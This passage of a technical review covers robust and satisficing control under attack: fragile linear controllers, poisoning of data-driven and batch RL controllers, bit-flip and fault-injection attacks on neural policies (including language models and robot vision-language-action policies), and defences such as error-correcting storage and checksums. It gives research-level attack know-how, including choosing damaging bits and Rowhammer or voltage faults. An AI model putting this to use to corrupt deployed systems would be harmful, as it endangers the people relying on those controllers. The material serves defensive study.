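Oversized uncertainty sets did the clearest damage in these experiments. On the continuous grid, Venkatesh and colleagues also tried an agent that considered every position within the attack budget, including those its past moves ruled out. This enlarged the uncertainty set without changing the budget. The agent's return fell from 3.7 to −0.6 without an attack, and from 2.0 to −26 under the search attack, where the agent did worse than one with no defence.

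The loss on the small grid is harder to classify. Much of the caution is needed to guard against an attacker if one can misreport a cell; otherwise it comes from a set that is too large. The policy is the same either way, so a designer can't tell from the unattacked return alone whether the caution is needed.

Training accounts for another part of the lost return. On CartPole, an ordinary network that used the cautious rule with no further training scored the full 500 points under the search attack, while the agent with extra cautious training averaged 459. In one run, that training reduced the unattacked return from 500 to 313 before Venkatesh and colleagues stopped it and restored an earlier version. On Walker2d, PROTECTED had a higher return under attack than WocaR had without one. PROTECTED can respond to the attacker, which explains part of this advantage, but such a wide gap suggests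 that WocaR's training also missed much better policies. WocaR's low unattacked return is therefore poor evidence that robustness requires giving up much of the unattacked return.

The loss that remains with a well-chosen set and an exact solution comes from the criterion itself. The linear results suggest that this loss is usually small for systems that are easy to steer. Any single fixed controller incurs it, including a satisficing one. In the one-number system, the satisficing design for a target of 4 has almost the same gain, and the same unattacked cost of 2.04, as the design for an attacker as powerful as the noise.

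Nobody has compared worst-case and satisficing methods on the walking robots used here. None of the 17 robust methods in RobustRLlib is satisficing, and the satisficing experiments described earlier used bandit problems, small tables of states or data sets. A satisficing method could avoid some losses from oversized sets, because its target limits how much protection it provides. But it would still have to search for the most damaging attack during training, so it would probably be just as prone to instability.

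## Attacks on the gains of linear controllers

A linear controller may have only a few coefficients, so engineers can often calculate the smallest change to them that makes the loop unstable. This change is sometimes very small, even for controllers that tolerate large changes in the machine. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, used examples from the literature to show that four standard design methods, including H-infinity control, had produced controllers that a tiny change in their coefficients would destabilise. The paper started a dispute over whether the methods or the examples were at fault.

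### Strong protection in one direction

The best-known example uses transfer functions, which describe how a system responds to signals as a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s. The controlled system is (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2). If the controller is N(s)/D(s), the loop is stable exactly when every root of

(s² − s − 2) D(s) + (s − 1) N(s)

has a negative real part.

The controller was designed for a high upper gain margin, the factor by which the loop's strength can rise before it becomes unstable. It reached a margin of 3.5, so the actuator could be three and a half times as strong as the model assumed. But a 0.08% fall in strength would destabilise the loop. The controller could tolerate a change of only 0.00002% in its 14 coefficients, by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure.

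The control theorist Mäkilä later found that they had miscalculated this controller. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, give the corrected version, with rounded coefficients here:

N(s) = 149.97s³ + 15,301s² + 30,568s + 15,417,

D(s) = s³ − 133.4s² − 14,821s − 27,028.

It is better, but a 0.35% fall in strength still destabilises it. Two coefficients of the loop's expanded polynomial are small differences between large numbers, so an attacker who changes those numbers slightly changes the coefficients a lot. The s³ coefficient is 15,151 − 14,690 = 461, where the first number comes from N and the second from D. Scaling N down by 0.35% takes 53 off the first number, which reduces the coefficient by more than a tenth. The s⁴ coefficient is 149.97 − 134.4 = 15.6.

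The objective created this problem. The machine and the controller are each unstable on their own, so the loop gain must stay above a minimum as well as below a maximum. Moreira and Basilio explain that raising the maximum as far as possible leaves almost no margin above the minimum.

An attacker could exploit this without altering the controller's memory, because weakening the actuator by 0.4% has the same effect as scaling N down by 0.4%. The design protects against one change in the machine but not against the opposite one. Keel and Bhattacharyya observe that fragile controllers usually have extremely poor gain and phase margins (the phase margin measures how much lag the loop can tolerate). Engineers normally check both, so they would probably reject this controller before anyone attacked it.

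### Whether the design methods were at fault

In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä argued that the examples were badly chosen, that the problem was already well known, and that changing either the optimisation criterion or how engineers implement the controller would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all these points.

Moreira and Basilio add an objection to the measure of controller fragility. If p is the list of coefficients and Δp a change that destabilises the loop, Keel and Bhattacharyya's margin is

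smallest ‖Δp‖ / ‖p‖,

the length of the smallest such change divided by the length of the whole list. They then read this ratio as the percentage by which every coefficient may change. Moreira and Basilio calculate that percentage directly, as

smallest ρ for which some Δp with |Δpᵢ| ≤ ρ|pᵢ| for every i destabilises the loop.

A root can become unstable only by crossing the imaginary axis. At each frequency, a crossing imposes two linear equations on Δp. A linear programme finds the smallest ρ for which these equations can be satisfied, and the margin is the smallest such ρ over all frequencies.

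The two measures differ most for a controller that holds an object up with an electromagnet. Its coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest destabilising change has a length of 1,179, which is negligible next to the largest coefficient, but almost all of it falls on the smallest coefficient and cuts it by 80%.

| Controller | Keel and Bhattacharyya's margin | Moreira and Basilio's margin |
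|---|---|---|
| High upper gain margin, as first published | 0.00002% | 0.038% |
| The same, corrected | 0.00009% | 0.14% |
| First-order controller chosen for comparison | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| H-infinity controller for another system | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Electromagnetic suspension | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³% | 6.6% |

A test on real hardware supports the same conclusion. Marques (1999), in *The robustness of H-infinity control*, designed an H-infinity controller for a simple robot arm. The controller was fragile by Keel and Bhattacharyya's margin, but the destabilising change would have altered the leading coefficients by far more than 1,000%. The controller worked on the arm, even with its coefficients perturbed by 200%.

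Neither margin fits an intruder who can overwrite only one stored coefficient. Moreira and Basilio's percentage suits rounding errors and wear, which affect all the coefficients at once. Against an intruder, the designer would also need to know how far each coefficient can change on its own.

Better objectives remove most of the problem. For the system in the first example, Moreira and Basilio used H-infinity design to maximise the gain and phase margins together, and obtained

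(4,027s + 4,037.5) / (s − 3,023).

It tolerates a 14.2% change in every coefficient, about a hundred times as much as the corrected controller does. The limit comes from the s² coefficient of the loop's polynomial, which is 4,027 − 3,023 − 1 = 1,003 and reaches zero when an attacker lowers the 4,027 and raises the 3,023 by 14.2% each.

Controllers can also be nearly optimal without being very fragile. The H-infinity controller that tolerates the largest additive error in the model of this system is (12s + 12)/(s − 7). Its criterion value is 12, where lower is better, and it tolerates coefficient changes of 7.7%. The first-order controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya chose for comparison has a value of 15, which is 25% worse, but it tolerates changes of 11.2%, which is 45% more.

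These replies show that H-infinity design need not produce fragile controllers. A designer still needs to check for fragility, because none of these criteria includes changes to the controller's own coefficients.

Optimisation can also make a controller sensitive to small changes in its coefficients, even without a badly chosen margin. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* derives a controller that makes two masses joined by a spring settle as fast as possible. The optimal controller places all six roots of the loop's polynomial at −0.7746. Rounding its coefficients to five significant digits scatters the roots and leaves the slowest with a real part of −0.66. They move this far because a root repeated six times shifts roughly in proportion to the sixth root of the change in the coefficients, and the sixth root of 0.00001 is about 0.15.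 The rounded loop is still stable but settles about 15% more slowly.

### Adding gain changes to the uncertainty set

Non-fragile design deals with the problem directly by including changes to the gain among the possible attacks. In its worst-case form, the designer chooses the K that

minimises over K: max { J(K + Δ; A, B) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, (A, B) in the uncertainty set }.

The earlier one-number example, in which the attacker shifts a stored gain, is the simplest case. Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, describe several ways to handle larger controllers. Some designers restrict the controller to a simple fixed structure, and others choose the version whose closed-loop roots move least when the coefficients change. For linear quadratic controllers, some kinds of gain change lead to convex problems that standard software can solve. Most of this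 work assumes that the error adds to the gain, as in the one-number example, but some assumes that it multiplies the gain, so larger gains have larger errors.

These methods require a model of the machine. Li and colleagues ask how much change a gain can tolerate when the designer has recorded data but no model.

### Gains designed from data

The records come from a linear system with unknown A and B, disturbed by noise that stays within a known bound. Many pairs (A, B) could have produced the same records, so the designer looks for a gain K that stabilises all of them. Something then changes K to K + Δ. Li and colleagues mention rounding, faulty sensors and falsified training data as possible causes. They measure the gain's tolerance by μ(K), the largest ρ such that

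A + B(K + Δ) is stable for every ‖Δ‖ < ρ and every (A, B) that fits the records.

For a controller with one action, ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of gain changes. A higher μ means a less fragile controller. In the terms used earlier, μ is a maximum radius where the target is only stability.

Li and colleagues prove that μ is zero exactly when the records don't vary enough to separate the effect of the state from the effect of the actions. Suppose an engineer records a one-number system without noise while an old controller, u = −0.5x, is running, and the state halves at each step. The records show only that A − 0.5B = 0.5. A gain of −0.5 works for every pair that fits, but B could have any value, so every other gain fails for some pair. If B is 100 and A is 50.5, raising the gain by 0.01 changes the growth factor from 0.5 to 1.5. Li and colleagues call this extreme fragility. The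 designer can detect it before using the controller by checking the rank of the matrix of recorded states and actions.

At the other extreme, μ is infinite only if the records identify the system exactly and B is zero, so the actions have no effect. Every useful gain therefore has a finite μ.

Computing μ exactly is hard in general, so Li and colleagues compute a lower bound, λ. They look for a single matrix P such that

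P − (A + BK + BΔ) P (A + BK + BΔ)ᵀ is positive definite

for every permitted Δ and every system that fits the records. Such a P proves stability, much as a steadily falling energy would. Because the same P works for every Δ, the proof also covers an attacker who keeps changing the gain while the loop runs, which μ does not. A semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem, finds the gain with the highest λ.

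They tested this on a cart with two state variables, position and velocity, where

A = [1, 1; 0, 1] and B = [0.5; 1].

In the first test the designer knows A and B, and in the second has only four noisy transitions. The gains −[a, b] that stabilise the real cart form a triangle, given by a > 0, b < 2 and b > a/2. The true tolerance of a gain is its distance from the nearest side, so the guarantees can be compared with it.

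| What the designer knows | Gain | Guaranteed tolerance λ | True tolerance on the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −[1, 1] | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| A and B | −[0.667, 1.333], highest λ | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Four noisy transitions | −[1.35, 1.70] | 0.055 | 0.300 |
| Four noisy transitions | −[1.426, 1.782], highest λ | 0.087 | 0.218 |

When the designer does not know A and B, the best guarantee falls from 0.667 to 0.087. In the second test, the gain with the better guarantee tolerates less on the real cart than the other gain does, because the guarantee must cover every cart that fits the records and the real cart is not the hardest of these. Choosing a gain by the bound also loses some tolerance when the designer knows A and B. The largest circle that fits in the triangle has its centre at −[0.764, 1.236] and a radius of 0.764, so the gain with the highest λ falls about 13% short of the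 best possible tolerance.

The last test used a fighter aircraft model with six state variables and two actions. For each noise level, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of 30 records and averaged the highest λ. The average was 2.976 without noise, the same value that a designer who knows the model would get, and fell steadily towards zero as the noise increased. With noisier records, the designer can guarantee less protection against changes to the gain.

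The tests did not include an attacker, but the guarantee covers the most damaging change within the ball. A more serious limit in practice is that λ concerns only stability, so a gain with a high λ can still control the machine badly after an attack.

### What a budget and a target would prescribe

None of these papers compares worst-case and satisficing designs for changes to a gain. The figures below come from an untested calculation for the cart that assumes the designer knows A and B. The performance measure is the loop's largest absolute eigenvalue, which is the factor by which deviations are multiplied per step in the long run. Lower values are better, and the loop is unstable above 1.

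For any required factor, the set of gains that meet it is again a triangle. Both designers choose the centre of the largest circle inside the triangle, much as they chose the midpoint of an interval in the one-number system. The circle's radius is both the worst-case designer's budget and the largest gain change that keeps the cost within the satisficing designer's target.

| Target: highest acceptable factor | Matching budget on gain changes | Gain under both methods | Factor with no attack |
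|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | −[0.88, 1.43] | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | −[0.80, 1.36] | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | −[0.76, 1.28] | 0.31 |
| 1 (stability only) | 0.76 | −[0.76, 1.24] | 0.38 |

The choice of method depends on whether the designer can better justify a performance target or an attack budget. An engineer who knows that deviations must at least halve at every step would choose −[0.88, 1.43], which becomes unstable if an attacker changes the gain by 0.57. An engineer who expects changes of up to 0.64 would choose −[0.76, 1.28]. Against a weaker attacker with a budget of 0.21, that gain's worst factor is 0.58 rather than 0.50. In this example, overestimating the budget does less harm than setting too strict a target, although the task may require a strict target.

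No gain survives an attacker who can change it by more than 0.76 in any direction, so neither method protects against an intruder with full access to the memory.

### Training data that produce a chosen controller

The guarantees for data-driven gains assume that the records have not been tampered with and contain only limited noise. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) showed how an attacker can mislead a learner by changing only the recorded rewards. The learner estimates the system's dynamics, A and B, and the loss function from the records, then computes the optimal linear quadratic controller for those estimates. The attack leaves the estimates of A and B unchanged but makes the learner optimise a false loss function. The attacker can impose only linear controllers that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

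In the test, a simulated vehicle was supposed to drive to the origin, and the attacker wanted it to stop one unit away. The learner learned from 400 recorded steps. After the attack, it adopted the attacker's policy exactly. The changes to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

The false rewards in this attack barely changed the gain K in the policy u = Kx + k, but they moved one entry of the constant k from nearly zero to a magnitude of about 1.35. The loop stayed stable and reliably drove the vehicle to the wrong place. A non-fragile design that allows for changes in K alone would not cover this attack, however large the changes it tolerates.

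Later work extended the attack to other design methods and other data. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied methods that compute a controller directly from data, without fitting a model, and found that very small changes to the data could seriously worsen the resulting controller. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (2023) alters the recorded states instead of the rewards. In one test, on a random system with four state variables, the learner again adopted the attacker's chosen policy.

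Digge and colleagues describe an attack that destabilises the machine under any gain that looks stabilising. The attacker falsifies the states so that the records appear to come from A + δI instead of A. Each eigenvalue of the true closed loop then equals the apparent one minus δ. The designer makes the apparent eigenvalues smaller than 1 in absolute value, so if δ is at least 2, all the true ones are larger than 1 in absolute value. If δ is smaller, at least one gain stabilises both systems, so the attack may fail.

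Digge and colleagues tested δ = −2 on a simulated chemical reactor with 15 recorded steps. The design software reported a stable loop, but the real loop diverged. They regard the attack as hard to detect, but in the version that produces one continuous set of records, the false states soon grew far larger than the true ones. A deviation that actually halves at each step would appear to change sign and grow by half, because 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. An engineer with a rough idea of how the reactor behaves should notice that.

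A defender can use the same idea against an attacker who is still learning. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who observes a system to learn the most damaging linear attack. While the intruder gathers data, the defender adds an extra feedback term Λx, so the intruder learns the best attack on a system that differs from the one it will later face. The defender chooses Λ to bring the learned attack close to a harmless one while keeping Λ small. In simulations on an aircraft model, this deception made the learned attacks less damaging. Fotiadis and colleagues note that the reverse problem, in which an attacker misleads a defender who is learning a controller, is mathematically easier.

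### Defending the data

Worst-case design still works if the designer can put a bound on how much an attacker has changed the records. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, allow any change to the recorded states and actions within a quadratic bound, such as a limit on the change's total energy. They derive conditions, which software can check, for a single gain to stabilise every system that could have produced the altered records. They test stability with one matrix P for all of these systems, as Li and colleagues do. For common types of error, the conditions are exact, so if they fail, no gain passes this test.

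A satisficing designer who does not know the bound could still use the same conditions by raising the bound until no gain satisfies them and keeping the last gain that did. That gain would tolerate the largest change to the data, but none of these papers tests this method.

Data lose their value when an attacker can change them without limit. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) assumes that the designer keeps some sensor records in protected storage and that an attacker can rewrite the others at will. It proves that no test on the data alone can reliably detect the attack. For example, if an unprotected sensor measures position plus velocity and the attacker subtracts the velocity from its records, the result is identical to unaltered records from a machine whose sensor measures only position.

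The designer therefore can't use the unprotected records to rule out any machine that fits the protected ones, and Shinohara and colleagues prove that a worst-case designer does best by ignoring the unprotected records. The designer also can't guarantee from the data that an unprotected output, such as a temperature, will stay within a safe range. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the records of every output that has a safety limit.

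Their own controller, Secure DeePC, starts with the protected records and adds a small random signal to its actions. It uses live measurements, which they assume the attacker can't falsify, to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on the protected ones and the actions. It then reconstructs the original records and switches to a design based on all of them. If the protected sensors are enough to determine the full state, then after a finite time it matches a controller designed from the true model. Until the switch, it can't enforce limits on the unprotected outputs.

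## Attacks on the stored weights of neural network policies

A neural network policy may have billions of weights, and changing a few of them usually matters less than changing one of a linear controller's few coefficients. But an attacker who knows the network can search for weights that matter more, and in some robot policies altering three bits is enough to make every task fail.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong weight

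To run a network on a small computer, designers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor shared by many weights. If the scale factor is 0.004, the integer 20 stands for a weight of 0.08. Flipping the integer's lowest bit changes the weight by only 0.004, but flipping its highest bit, which determines the sign, changes the integer to −108 and the weight to −0.432.

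Some bits flip by accident because of radiation, ageing or a low supply voltage. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that errors increase rapidly as the voltage falls, and that an attacker may lower it on purpose. Attackers can also use Rowhammer, which disturbs bits in one part of a memory chip by accessing neighbouring parts very often. It works even if the attacker has no permission to write to the memory that holds the weights.

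Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that the damage from flipping bits in a network's stored weights depends heavily on which bits are flipped. They attacked ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and stores its weights in 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

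Most random flips land in low-order bits or in weights that hardly affect the output. If 1,000 of the 93 million bits were dangerous, 100 random flips would have about a 0.1% chance of hitting at least one. An attacker who knows the weights can find these bits from the same gradients that training uses.

Random bit flips are more dangerous in floating-point weights. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight ruined ResNet-18.

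Networks with 8-bit weights still keep a few numbers, such as the constants that each layer adds, at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured the damage from single random flips in image classifiers and language models. In ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for a flip in the high-precision numbers and zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights. The 8-bit weights take up as much as 99.8% of the memory, so tests that spread flips evenly across it almost never hit the more vulnerable high-precision numbers.

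### Robot policies

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One policy, OpenVLA, picks each movement from a fixed list of values, much as a language model picks words. π₀ and π₀.₅ start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks.

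| Policy and setting | No attack | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 88% | 0% after 3 | 80% after 300 |
| π₀, simulation | 70% | 0% after about 100 | Almost unchanged after 300 |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 93% | 0% after 300 | 97% after 300 |
| π₀.₅, real robot arm | 70% | 0% after 100 | 80% after 100 |

On the longest simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed after a single bit flip, although it completed only half of them without any flips. Gao and colleagues think small errors build up over the roughly 200 steps of a task. This is plausible, but three flips changed the average movement by about 60% of its normal size, so some of the damage was probably immediate.

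The reason π₀ and π₀.₅ withstand more bit flips is less clear. They refine each movement over several steps, which may reduce errors, but the tests don't separate this effect from other differences between the policies.

On the real arm, Gao and colleagues wrote the altered values directly into the policy instead of causing hardware faults. Of the 100 chosen flips, 96 changed a sign bit, while the random flips fell on all eight bit positions, so part of the difference between chosen and random flips comes from the position of the bit. They don't claim that an attacker could cause 100 to 300 chosen faults in practice. Earlier hardware attacks have produced about as many flips as an attack on OpenVLA needs, but which bits an attacker can reach depends on the device.

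The attacker in these tests could change only 8-bit weights. If policies resemble the classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, an attacker who could also change the high-precision numbers might need fewer bit flips.

### Faults while an agent is learning

Some agents keep learning after deployment, so an attacker can corrupt what they learn as well as what they do. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of Q-learning on a small chip and briefly disturbed its power supply or clock. Most of the tests used Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes.

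| How the agent stores its values | Faults during learning | Faults during use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary table | Wrong, infinite or undefined values | Wrong actions |
| Table with robust Q-learning | The same kinds of error | Wrong actions |
| Three copies of the table | Voting corrects errors in one copy | Wrong actions, less consistently |
| Linear formula | Very large or infinite weights | Wrong actions |
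| Small neural network | All 340 weights undefined in the worst trials | Wrong actions in a small share of trials |

Faults during use had only brief effects because they changed an action but not the stored values. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, had found the same with accidental faults. In a grid world, an error lasting one step hardly affected the agent's success because later actions compensated for it, but an error that stayed in memory did far more harm.

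Whether an agent recovers from a stored error depends on the kind of error. Q-learning updates each value by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + β max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each update removes a tenth of an error, so an error of 1,000 falls below 1 after 66 updates if the other values are right. An infinite value stays infinite, and the maximum passes it on to every action that leads to that state. When Slooff and colleagues inserted wrong values into the linear agents, the agents recovered from 84 of the 127 finite values that changed their policy, but from only 10 of the 84 infinite or undefined ones.

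The researchers then attacked a simulated traffic light that learns from the queues at a crossroads. One infinite value raised the accumulated waiting time about 148-fold, from 133 to roughly 19,500 seconds. The traffic light didn't recover in the remaining 100 rounds of learning, although the error had spread to only about 4% of the table. Attacks during use mostly crashed the chip, and none reliably forced a wrong signal.

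Robust Q-learning is a worst-case method, and it gave no protection. It replaces the value of the next state with

(1 − R) V(s′) + R · min V,

where min V is the value of the worst state anywhere. With R = 0.2, as in these tests, the agent prepares for an environment that sends it to the worst state a fifth of the time. The uncertainty set covers changes in the environment but not in the table, so a fault in the table is outside anything the method prepares for.

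Keeping three copies of the table and taking a majority vote worked much better. In 200 attacks on the traffic light's updates, 72 caused an error, and the vote corrected every one. The other 128 halted the chip, so an attacker could still disable the traffic light. Slooff and colleagues didn't attack the voting step or more than one copy at a time. Voting also wouldn't correct a false reward, because it would reach all three copies. The attacks relied on a timing signal from the chip's own software, which a real device wouldn't provide.

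### Measuring an attack by the number of flips

Both worst-case and satisficing designs need a measure of attack size, but the usual distances describe bit flips poorly. With the scale factor of 0.004, a sign flip changes one weight by 0.512. A limit of 0.05 on the change to each weight excludes all flips in the top four bits. Raising the limit to 0.512 includes them, but also lets the attacker change every weight by that much at once, which would make the network useless.

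Euclidean distance has a different problem, because it doesn't reflect how much work an attack takes. Flipping three sign bits takes far less work than flipping the lowest bit in 49,152 different weights, but both change the weights by the same distance.

Rakin et al. and Stutz et al. measure the size of an attack by the number of bits it flips. Under this measure, a worst-case designer maximises the lowest return that an attacker can force with up to N flips, while a satisficing designer maximises the number of flips the policy can tolerate while keeping its return at or above the target.

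Because the number of flips, N, is a whole number, policies can tie, and the proof that the two methods agree may fail. As with the safety stop, if a worst-case designer sets N so high that every policy fails completely, they can't rank the policies, but a satisficing designer can still prefer the one that survives the most flips.

Computing either objective exactly is infeasible for a large network. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to flip 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits, so researchers search for damaging combinations and can't rule out worse ones. If a search finds three flips that ruin a policy, the true radius is at most two.

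The count is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some bits are easier to reach than others. A designer who knew the device could count only reachable bits or give more weight to those that are harder to reach, but would have to redo the calculation for other hardware.

Gao and colleagues come close to the satisficing objective by measuring how many flips a policy survives before its success collapses. But neither they nor the other policy studies described here train a policy to increase that number.

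### Training a network to tolerate changed weights

One way to prepare a policy for corrupted weights is to train it with errors in them. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) did this for a simulated drone that uses Q-learning to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. At each training step, the method computes the usual update and another using a copy of the network with randomly flipped bits, then applies both. The table shows how often the drone arrived.

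| Share of bits flipped at random | Ordinary training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

This protection did not reduce performance when there were no errors. The policy takes up 1.1 megabytes, so an error rate of 1% means almost 90,000 flipped bits. The training improves average performance under random flips, but chosen flips can do far more damage. OpenVLA kept working after 300 random flips but failed after three chosen ones. The drone tests therefore give no estimate of how many chosen flips the policy could withstand.

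Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, trained game-playing agents with noisy weights to protect them from falsified observations. This reduced the damage in all three games they tried, but they didn't test altered weights.

Stutz and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand deliberately chosen bit flips in their stored weights. Before each update, their method searches for a damaging set of flips within a fixed budget and trains the network to work despite them, which is a form of worst-case optimisation. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, up to 320 chosen flips could push an unprotected network's error rate above 90%, which is no better than guessing. With this training, the error rate under attack was 26%.

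Stutz and colleagues combined training on random bit flips with weight clipping, which keeps all weights within a narrow range during training. Clipping reduces the change that one flip can cause, but it also shrinks the useful weights, so smaller changes alone probably don't explain the benefit. They attribute the benefit to redundancy, because a network without large weights has to rely on more weights. The combination also protected surprisingly well against flips chosen by an attacker.

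None of these training methods guarantees protection against an attack that the search missed. Stutz and colleagues describe an earlier defence that stored each weight as a single bit and withstood one kind of chosen attack, but soon failed against another.

Stutz and colleagues mention work that certifies classifiers, which guarantees robustness to any change up to a fixed size in every weight. If a certificate allows changes of 0.012 and the scale factor is again 0.004, it covers any number of flips in the two lowest bits of every weight, but none in the six higher bits, where most of the danger lies. A policy would also need a proof about the whole feedback loop, because a certificate for one decision doesn't limit how errors build up over many.

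### Storage that corrects errors

Error-correcting storage adds check bits to a group of data bits to form a codeword. It restores the data exactly if at most t bits of the codeword are wrong, whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. If such a code covered every bit of a policy, then after any t bit flips the policy would still meet every target it meets without an attack, and this could be proved without simulating the policy.

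Ordinary error-correcting codes for memory usually correct only one error per word. Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors at a bit error rate of 1%. An attacker can also aim several bit flips at the same word.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that correct 4 or 12 errors per codeword. To save memory, it protects only the higher bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive weights. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword, so an attacker without the key can't easily concentrate bit flips in one codeword.

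With this scattering, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had 95% accuracy after 500 chosen flips, which put at most three errors in any codeword. Each codeword could correct four. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, the same flips put up to 14 errors in a codeword, and accuracy fell to 10%.

In the version for language models, each codeword covers 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 errors in it. Flipping only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, so the code corrects any number of these flips in the protected layers, provided the check bits are intact. Flipping a second bit in some weights can defeat the code. On a small language model, an attacker who knew which weights shared a codeword needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did without protection. The key makes this attack harder, but an attacker who obtains it can again cause more errors in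 a codeword than the code can correct.

In a test on the larger ImageNet dataset, the error-correcting code repaired every codeword it covered, but bit flips in unprotected weights kept accuracy at 1.5%. Rahaman and colleagues tested classifiers and language models, but not policies.

Gao and colleagues tested partial protection on OpenVLA by assuming that the attacker couldn't alter one early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights. They let the attacker choose new bit flips among the rest. The policy succeeded in 80% of trials after three flips, 83% after ten and 60% after 100. When they protected a random 3% of the weights instead, the policy succeeded in only 10% of trials after three flips.

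With a target of 75%, the partly protected policy passed the test with ten flips and failed the one with 100, while the unprotected policy failed with three. The policies differ even more in fragility, the shortfall from the target per flip. The unprotected policy missed the target by 75 percentage points after three flips, so its fragility is at least 25 points per flip. The partly protected policy's fragility was 0.15 points per flip in these tests, though untested attacks could raise it.

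The same approach didn't stop the attack on π₀ when it protected 14% of the part that generates movements. Full protection needs more memory. For a policy with seven billion 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would take about 0.9 gigabytes.

### When to restore the weights instead

Once a policy has stopped learning, its designer knows exactly what its weights should be and can keep a protected copy, compare checksums (short codes calculated from the weights) and restore any weights that have changed. This undoes attacks of any size without making the policy less efficient. Robust optimisation requires finding a single set of weights that still works after many different changes, and designers can't yet prove that they have found one for a large policy.

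Checks on the weights can also reveal attacks that performance tests miss. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that altered bits can make a robot policy fail when a particular object is in view, while reducing its success rate in ordinary scenes by at most 1.5 percentage points. Such a policy could still meet its target in every routine test.

Rahaman and colleagues tested detection and repair on a language model with eight billion weights. An attack with 160 bit flips cut its score on a multiple-choice exam from 70% to 37%, and repair brought it back to 70%. They also designed a circuit that checks weights as the processor loads them. It detects any single bit flip in a block of 16 weights and adds 0.4% to the area of a small test processor. These results should carry over to policies better than results about training do, because restoring a policy's original bits also restores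 its original behaviour.

Looking for unusual values has less overhead but is less reliable, because a sign flip often produces a weight that would be normal elsewhere in the network. Wan and colleagues proposed this method for navigation policies in 2021. Combined with a change to training, it as much as doubled the success rate under random faults. Abumandour and colleagues found that limiting values to their normal range didn't help their classifiers against attack.

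The correct weights must be restored before the controlled system can no longer recover. In the one-number system, changing the stored gain from −0.8 to −0.1 makes a deviation grow by 10% per step. If the machine can recover from a tenfold increase, checking every ten steps is enough for this attack, but checking every fifty is too late. An attacker who changed the gain to +0.8 would double the deviation at every step, so it would be 1,024 times as large after ten steps. If the controller rejected any gain outside the range from −1.5 to 0, the deviation could grow to at most 6.2 times its original size in ten steps.

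Limits of this kind and robust training are therefore useful alongside checks. With checks, the policy has to withstand an attack only until the next check, which is much easier than withstanding it indefinitely. A satisficing designer could maximise the number of flips the policy survives until the next check.

Robust optimisation is still necessary when there is no correct value to restore, for example when an attacker changes the machine itself. Learning agents are harder to protect because their weights are supposed to change, and a checksum can't distinguish a good update from a corrupted one. Keeping three copies, as in the traffic light, helps with this but doesn't protect against a false reward. Restoration also fails if an intruder can rewrite the weights, the checksums and the protected copy.

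Even when a check detects an attack, the device needs something safe to do while its weights are repaired. A robot arm can usually stop, but a drone in flight needs a simple backup controller, preferably stored in memory that the attacker can't reach.
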